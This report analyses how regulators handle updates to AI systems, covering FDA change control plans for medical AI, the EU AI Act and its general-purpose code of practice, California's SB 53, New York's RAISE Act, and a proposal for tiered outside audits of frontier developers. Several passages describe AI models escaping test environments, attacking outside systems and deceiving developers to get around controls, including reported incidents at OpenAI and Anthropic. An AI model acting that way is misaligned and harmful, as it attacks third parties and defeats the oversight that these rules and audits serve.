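Under the code for autonomous ships, the owner and supplier in effect decide whether a software update is important enough for a survey. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a maker settle that question before writing the update. The maker submits the device with a change control plan, which describes the changes it may introduce later and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can introduce those changes without asking again.

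Without a plan, a maker generally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every three months might have to make four submissions a year.

### What the law and the guidance require

Congress created these plans in December 2022, in section 360e–4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval for a weak device by promising to improve it. FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

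The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It isn't binding. It keeps the three parts that FDA set out in more detail in December 2024:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to introduce. It also states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
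- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users. It includes the pass marks for each test.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then the effect of all the changes together.

According to FDA's December 2024 guidance, three kinds of change may be suitable for approval in advance. A maker may improve accuracy by retraining on new data of the same kind, accept new inputs such as images from another make of scanner, or tune the device for a particular group of patients within the approved population. The device must keep its intended use. FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes because it has to judge each one in advance.

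The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and suggests that makers set boundaries on such updates. A model could therefore, in principle, keep learning in service, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission to do so. Makers generally keep their models frozen after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after its release.

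The rules also guard against a slow decline over many updates. If a test let each version be up to 2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points and still all pass. FDA asks makers to test each new version against both the original and the latest version, which prevents this and keeps an update from undoing earlier improvements. Similarly, when a device reaches the market by being substantially equivalent to an older device, the statute allows comparison only with the version of the older device that FDA cleared before any planned changes.

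### A feeding-tube reader retrained on new hospitals

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. FDA leaves out the numbers, so the ones here are invented.

Version 1.0 flags 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of well-placed tubes unflagged (its specificity). The plan lets the maker retrain the model on X-rays from more hospitals, as long as the images come from the same types of machine.

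The maker tests each new version on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 1,000 with well-placed ones, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. A model can do well on a test of this size partly by luck, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 86% for sensitivity and 82% for specificity.

| Update | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | What happens |
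| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1, retrained on X-rays from three more hospitals | 93% (90%) | 86% (84%) | The maker releases it under the plan |
| 1.2, retrained again on X-rays from a fourth | 95% (92%) | 81% (78%) | It fails on specificity and the maker doesn't release it |
| 2.0, which also looks for collapsed lungs | 93% (90%) for each task | 86% (84%) for each task | It is outside the plan and needs a new submission |

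The maker documents version 1.1, updates the label and tells the hospitals. Nobody at FDA examines the new version first.

Version 1.2 is the best of them at finding misplaced tubes. If 50 of every 1,000 X-rays show a misplaced tube, it would find about one more than version 1.1 but raise about 48 more false alarms. Some hospitals might accept that trade-off, but the maker can't argue for it after seeing the results, because the plan fixed the acceptable trade-off beforehand. FDA expects the plan to state that the maker will record such a failure and not introduce the change.

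The maker can repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. It can also retrain and try again, but repeated attempts make it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model whose true specificity is exactly 82% has about a 2.5% chance of passing this test. With 20 such models, each tested on new X-rays, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The record of failures would let an inspector see how many attempts came before the version that passed.

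Version 2.0 needs a new submission, however accurate it is, because the plan contains no test for collapsed lungs and finding them is a new use. In FDA's own example, the new function also needs a new submission, even though it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one.

A change on the list can still fall outside the plan. In another FDA example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

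A real update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, followed much the same steps as version 1.1. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the plan required the updated device to meet the original's statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The plan also required checking that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients, which can reveal poor performance that an average hides.

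### What the maker still decides

Under a plan, the regulator focuses on the procedure for making updates rather than on each update, much as a surveyor focuses on the records rather than the pump when a ship uses planned maintenance. When a maker later applies for another change, FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan but doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. The arrangement therefore depends on the maker testing each update honestly, even though it wants to release it.

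The penalties for departing from the plan are stronger than under the autonomous-ship code, where a missed survey after a software update doesn't clearly end the certificate. A departure would generally make a medical device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction, though, as with ships, the regulator must first find out about the departure.

A plan also permits changes without requiring them. FDA doesn't consider a maker to have departed from its plan if it never introduces the planned changes. The plan would not stop the maker of the feeding-tube reader from leaving version 1.0 in place after noticing that it was losing accuracy. A condition of class, by contrast, requires the shipowner to act by a deadline.

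### How many devices have plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had predetermined change control plans, as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). The shares probably differ mostly because the researchers counted different sets of devices. If both counts of the plans are right, 2024 accounts for about two-thirds of the three-year total, which would be odd for a method that FDA has been promoting. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. That makes sense because retraining on new images is easy to describe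 in advance and hospitals keep plenty of images to test on.

Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. One possible barrier is that a plan adds work and uncertainty to an application. If FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with the plan, FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, so a company that wants to start selling soon has a reason to drop it. Other makers may not intend to retrain their models.

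The researchers also looked for public information on four parts of each plan, namely the list of changes, the protocol, the arrangements for notifying users and the impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans, and the list of changes for 90%. These figures measure openness more than quality, since FDA reviews the full plan and a missing part may be in the confidential file. A hospital that buys a device without all four parts public can't easily tell what the maker may change or how it will test the result.

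Hospitals also need to know when a device's software is updated. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used the label or instructions, 33% a message in the software and 30% direct correspondence. Radiologists who have used a program for a year are unlikely to reread the instructions, so a label change alone is a poor way to tell them that the program now misses different things.

### Monitoring after release

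By June 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*. The paper argues that current rules provide no systematic way to respond when a model's performance drifts. FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event.

Recalls catch some problems. A study of 950 AI devices, reported in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of them to 182 recall events, most often over diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests many faults were there from the start, but the share of early recalls over a device's whole life is probably lower, because the newest devices had not been authorised long enough to have a late recall.

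Drift is hard to detect even when someone is looking for it. Suppose a hospital finds one misplaced tube a day and the program's sensitivity falls from 93% to 88%. The hospital would need about 240 misplaced tubes, or eight months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. This is an easy case, because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway and supplies the right answer. A maker that pooled data from ten such hospitals could detect the same fall in under a month, but it might then miss a fall that occurred at only one of them.

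The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they introduce planned changes, and their plans can list signs of drift that prompt retraining. Evidence that such monitoring works is limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of machine learning in use, in medicine and other fields. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes for monitoring and record-keeping, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods.

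### The European rule on substantial modifications

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for purposes such as hiring. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

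A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it, roughly, as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Version 1.1 of the feeding-tube reader would probably be exempt if the provider had documented the retraining, but version 2.0 would need a new assessment because its purpose is different.

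*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the model from time to time to maintain performance, and later argue that it had foreseen nearly every new version. For a medical device, an outside assessor could object to such a vague description. But for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself, so the same company writes the description and decides whether a change fits it. The lack of a required level of detail is therefore more serious for these systems.

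Medical devices in Europe must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. An update could therefore be exempt under one law and need review under the other. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the device rules as well, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reported that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans, so other countries may follow.

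The AI Act as passed in 2024 applied the high-risk duties to most systems outside regulated products from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, the duties don't yet apply to makers of medical devices. They already apply to providers of hiring software unless the delay became law before 2 August 2026.

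### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection is that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying for approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. A better kind of model may appear a year later, or doctors may find that the program fails on patients with an unusual implant.

One reply is that a plan can be useful even if it covers only some changes, because the maker can still take an unforeseen change through the ordinary process. The maker also doesn't have to predict the result of retraining. Before retraining, the maker of the feeding-tube reader knew what kind of data it would use and what scores version 1.1 would have to reach, but not what the new weights would be.

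This reply seems right about safety, since a narrow plan leaves unexpected changes under full review. But that review can considerably delay urgent repairs. A maker that finds an urgent, unexpected fault may need a new submission to repair it, and in the meantime the faulty version stays in hospitals or the maker withdraws it. Widening the plan to cover any future repair would avoid the delay, but the regulator would then be approving changes without knowing how to test them.

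### General-purpose models

FDA is still working out how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper seeking advice on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. FDA's paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants FDA to refine it (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

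A device maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model can't list changes to that model, because it doesn't control them. It could insist on a fixed version, but once the supplier stops offering that version, replacing the model may require a new submission.

The method is harder to apply to the general-purpose model itself. A change control plan works for the feeding-tube reader because the program has one task and testers know how to recognize a right answer. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and retraining it to write better code may change how it answers medical questions. A developer could test many of those tasks after each update, but not all of them.

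The pass marks in a medical plan are minimums, since a device that finds more misplaced tubes without more false alarms is better. A plan for a frontier model would also need maximums, because an improvement may itself be dangerous. A new version that is much better at breaking into computer systems could pass every minimum. For example, if the current version completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks, the plan might require an outside review before the release of any version that completes more than 20%.

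Some parts of an AI system suit the method better. A filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons has one task, so a developer could set the minimum share of dangerous requests it must block and of harmless requests it must let through. These shares are again sensitivity and specificity, and the developer could retrain the filter under a plan much like the one for the X-ray reader. But attackers adapt, so the test set would need new examples more often than a set of X-rays does.

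Abilities that nobody thought to test are the hardest to handle. In one of FDA's examples, which comes close to this problem, a maker retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and notices that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. FDA would require a new submission before the maker could advertise the prediction. That is reasonable for a bedside monitor, because nurses see only the outputs the maker chooses to display. But users of a general-purpose model can ask it for anything, including things its developer never advertised or noticed. A rule for these models would have to apply when someone discovers a significant new ability, whether or not the developer wants to sell it.

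## When the law requires a frontier model to be assessed again

The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance because the device has one task. Lawmakers instead let the developer of a frontier model change it at any time, but require a new assessment or a new public report if the change is large enough. The main rules are a European code of practice, a Californian law in force since January 2026, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027.

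How much work this creates depends on how often models change. Suppose a developer releases a new flagship model every six months, retrains each one twice before replacing it, and adds a tool or changes a setting every month. That makes 2 new models, 4 retrained versions and 12 smaller changes a year. The rules clearly apply to the new models. Under all three sets of rules, the developer initially judges whether each of the other 16 changes is material.

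The European drafters evidently expected developers to replace their models quickly. They require a developer to update its report on its most capable models every six months, but excuse it from an update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. (The proposed delay to the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems has since gone ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).)

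The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) singles out four risks in its safety and security chapter: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the developer analyses these and any other systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It describes this in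 a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These are validity conditions under another name. They may be the most useful part of the code, because the developer has to write them before it has a particular update to defend. For example, it might set a maximum score on a set of hacking tasks. But it could also write that its reasoning holds "while risks remain low", a condition that nobody could ever show had failed.

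The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change or new information has materially undermined the explanation. The code gives five examples:

- One of the stated conditions has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
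- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A model can therefore need a new assessment even if nobody has changed it, because a competitor's similar model caused harm or researchers found a better way to test for dangerous abilities. IACS members had no such rule when several of the Erika's sister ships developed structural problems.

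If the trigger is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. For other triggers, it must finish them within a "reasonable" time. The six-monthly update compares the model with the last report rather than the last version, so a developer that makes five small updates, each too minor to need its own assessment, still has to report their combined effect within six months.

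The developer can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, much as DNV's method allows evidence to be reused if a change hasn't affected it. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses, such as after a set period or amount of training. At least once every 12 months, it also reviews its framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks across all its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

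### Models similar to one already assessed

A developer can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur or have any known differences that would materially increase the risk. Its scores on quick benchmark tests must be no more than negligibly higher than the reference model's. A model that qualifies for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly updates and from outside evaluation, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

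It is hard to show with a benchmark of ordinary size that the difference between two models is negligible. If each model solves about half of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 tasks if the two scores are independent, but probably fewer for models from the same family, which tend to solve the same tasks. The code calls for a safety margin to cover this uncertainty but lets the developer choose its size.

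The code's rules on which models can serve as the reference are also fairly loose. A model released before the code was published in July 2025 can be used without ever having had a full assessment under the code, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. It is also unclear whether a model that had a reduced assessment can become the reference for the next one. If it can, minor increases in capability could add up to a major one, and the code would be better with something like the FDA's comparison of each new version with the original.

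If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of an incident, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A condition of class can also allow six months, but only after a surveyor has examined the defect.

### Outside evaluators and monitoring after release

Unless a model counts as similar, both the developer's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test it for systemic risks. The outside evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer that made a material change every month would therefore have evaluators at work almost continuously, or would have to release several changes together.

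There is an exception for a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. It may go ahead if it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

After release, the developer keeps gathering information about the model through methods such as user reports, rewards for finding flaws, and logs that protect users' privacy. It must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, to that version's written reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. This last version is particularly useful because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. The developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

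### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would come under the law if its developer added 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. The computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't count, however much it uses for each one.

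A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

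The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Each large developer has to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders can read the test and criticise it, but a developer could adopt a very loose test and comply just by applying it honestly. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update some of the law's definitions, such as that of a frontier model, but substantial modification isn't among the terms the department must review.

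Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and the two laws cover the same models, so the trigger for a new report is presumably the same too. But a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, so it might be able to define a substantial modification, which California has not done.

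| | EU code | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Voluntary, in support of binding duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| What prompts a new report | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risks is materially undermined | A new or substantially modified model | Presumably as in California |
| Regular review | Model report every six months, framework every 12 | Framework every 12 months | Presumably as in California |
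| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. This matters because a developer may use a changed model internally long before releasing it.

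Incident rules differ in what they cover as well as in their deadlines. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The European code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer there might not have to report the break-in unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

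Congress could override both state laws. When New York first passed its Act, *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* (Peltz and Lawrence, 2025) described an emerging national debate about whether federal law should override state rules on AI. New York finalised the Act three months later anyway, and the text that the New York State Senate published in April (*Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026) kept the starting date of 1 January 2027. Under California's law, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least equivalent.

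### Three changes to one model

A hypothetical large developer has signed the European code and releases a model in February 2027. The model completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer tells the AI Office that its reasoning holds only if that share stays below 20%. Under the developer's Californian framework, a modification is substantial if further training uses more than 10% of the original computing power.

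Over the next five months, the developer fine-tunes the model on programming problems, then gives it a tool for running programs on a rented server, and finally lets it use 10 times as much computation to reason before answering.

| Change | Hacking tasks completed afterwards | EU code | California, and presumably New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original computing power | 17% | Still within the stated condition, so the developer must judge whether the change is material | No new report |
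| Server tool | 24% | The condition fails, so a new assessment and updated report must come before release | No new report |
| Larger reasoning budget | 31% | The same again, if the updated report set a limit of 30% | No new report |

By July the model completes more than twice as many hacking tasks as it did in February, but neither state law has clearly required the developer to publish anything. This is because the framework measures only training, and two of the changes involved none. A test based on what the model can do would have detected those two changes. But a model with a new tool arguably isn't a "modified version" of the model, so even a good framework might not make publication mandatory.

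The European rule works better here because it names tools and computation per answer as possible grounds for an update. It is weakest on the fine-tune, which raises the score from 12% to 17%. That is an increase of more than two-fifths, but a developer eager to release could call it immaterial because the score stays under the limit.

A thorough first assessment would have made the later results less surprising. The code requires testing to match the model's expected use, including with tools the developer is planning or considering, and what people who might misuse the model could get out of it. If the developer was already considering the server tool in February, it should have tested the model with that kind of tool then.

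The AI Office might still learn of a change after it has reached users. The developer has five business days after confirming its updated report to send it to the Office. If it confirms the report on Friday 7 May and releases the server tool on Monday 10 May, the Office might not see the report until 14 May, four days after users got the tool. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

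### What regulators can do without a certificate

No regulator issues a certificate under any of these rules, so nothing lapses on a set date. The AI Office receives the model report but doesn't have to approve it before release, and in the two states the developer publishes its own report. A ship that misses its annual survey loses class automatically, but a model whose six-monthly update is overdue stays on sale until a regulator notices and acts.

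The European Commission has been able to act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the most extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also make a developer's promises legally binding.

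The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can ask for access to the weights and for every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. This is the nearest equivalent to suspending a ship's class. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the systemic risks from the model change significantly, so closing a case doesn't protect later versions indefinitely.

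California's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The European maximum for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties.

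### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

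The AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. This matters for reassessment because most of the triggers that give a developer a firm deadline depend on releasing something, and a model may become dangerous during training or testing, before there is any release to delay. The code calls for risk assessment throughout development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the scope of the Act.

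*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If the code's five-day deadline applied, the AI Office should have received a report whether or not OpenAI published anything. An investigation could help settle whether that deadline covers a model still in testing.

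### Whether developers should decide when to reassess

Developers are the first to know when a model has changed, and they can test it before anyone outside has access. They can run automated tests on every version, while an outside evaluation takes weeks. A legislature also can't list in advance every change that might matter. A rule written when developers improved models mainly through training could easily have left out reasoning budgets, as California's definition of a frontier model does.

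Regulators would struggle to do the work themselves. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If one evaluation took five people 20 working days, and each person worked 220 days a year, the unit could complete about 79 evaluations a year if its staff did nothing else. Ten developers that each made one material change a month would need 120 evaluations a year.

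However, the developer has the same incentive as the owner and supplier of an autonomous ship to call a change minor, because it can then release the change immediately. Under the European wording, a developer must act when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that its earlier reasoning no longer holds, so a developer that tests less will have fewer grounds to act. The duties to run regular tests and monitor the model after release reduce this problem, but the developer chooses when to run the lighter tests.

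California and New York both left out the independent audits that earlier bills had included, according to MultiState and the law firm ZwillGen. An outsider who suspects a developer has missed a substantial modification can compare the developer's framework with its public reports, but without audits may have no way to learn of a change the developer never announced.

Developers should probably be the first to decide whether a change needs a new assessment, given how many changes there are, but someone else should check the decisions that avoid one. The European code already requires signatories to keep track of key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. The Office could ask for a list of every change to a model, with the developer's reason for treating it as minor, and re-examine a few at random. Suppose the developer with 16 smaller changes a year had treated them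 all as minor and was wrong about four. Checking four at random would have about a 73% chance of finding at least one mistake.

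## Outside audits of frontier developers, with findings that expire

The rules in Europe, California and New York leave the developer to decide whether a changed model needs a new assessment. Nobody outside the company routinely checks that decision, though an auditor with enough access could. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use unpublished information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and that each finding expire when the facts behind it change.

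Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in the same month to promote such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute runs pilots but doesn't aim to become an auditor itself. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that would gain business or influence if audits spread, such as the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

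The proposal is to audit the whole company. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the public chatbot could describe it correctly and still give a misleading picture of the company. In shipping, class is assigned to individual ships, although separate audits cover the managers' safety procedures.

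### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can see | Reliance on the developer's word | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavy | Now |
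| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; staff in several departments | Moderate; the auditor gathers evidence directly but assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety | Small; the auditor assumes that its monitoring tools work | Possibly early 2027 |
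| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the computing hardware and short-notice inspections of sites | Almost none; the auditor assumes that the developer may be trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and wouldn't know about a second system that nobody mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers are using. These checks would expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-planned fraud.

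Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The levels describe how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Customers could easily mistake a high level for a good grade, much as people read more into a class certificate than the classification society promises.

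The top two levels aren't feasible yet, largely because the auditor has to show that something doesn't exist, such as a secret training run. One method is to account for all of the developer's computing. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, and its records leave 2% of their computing time over 30 days unexplained. That gap equals 2,000 chips running for the full 30 days, which could be enough for a lot of undisclosed training.

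At AAL-4 the auditor also has to consider that the records may be false. It would need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and chips that can prove which program they are running, and it would destroy some chips to look for tampering. Researchers are working on parts of this, and more than 100 of them discussed such techniques at a May 2026 workshop held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

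A shortage of people is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, so auditors couldn't have offered the highest levels to every developer even with the right tools.

### Findings that expire

An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes:

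- Governance, safety culture and security change slowly. The auditor examines them in depth once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release or an incident happens at a particular time and prompts a review of its own.
- The settings and behaviour of a live system can change at any moment, so software monitors them continuously and alerts the auditor.

Each finding is valid only under stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. When a material change breaks a condition, the auditor flags or downgrades the finding until someone reviews it. Developers should warn auditors of changes in advance, and auditors should not overreact to small ones.

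The expiry of a finding resembles the automatic suspension of a ship's class, but either a missed deadline or a change to the AI system can trigger it. A finding could lapse the day after the audit if the developer replaced the model that day.

The auditor also needs a way to detect changes that the developer doesn't report. Brundage and colleagues point to stampr-AI, an early tool that queries a model from outside and checks whether its "fingerprint" has changed. Such a tool can show that the model is different, but someone still has to work out whether the difference matters.

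### A sample certificate and three changes

The proposal doesn't include a sample certificate, so the one below is imaginary. An auditor issues it at AAL-2 on 1 March 2027, with two findings. Finding A is that model 3.2, with its safeguards, gives beginners no significant help with serious cyberattacks. Finding B is that the developer follows its own release procedure.

| Validity condition | How the auditor checks it | Finding affected |
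| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights are identical to those the auditor tested | Automated comparison every day | A |
| The model's only tools are web search and a sandbox with no internet connection | Automated alert when the settings change | A |
| The safety filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests | 1,000 new test requests every week | A |
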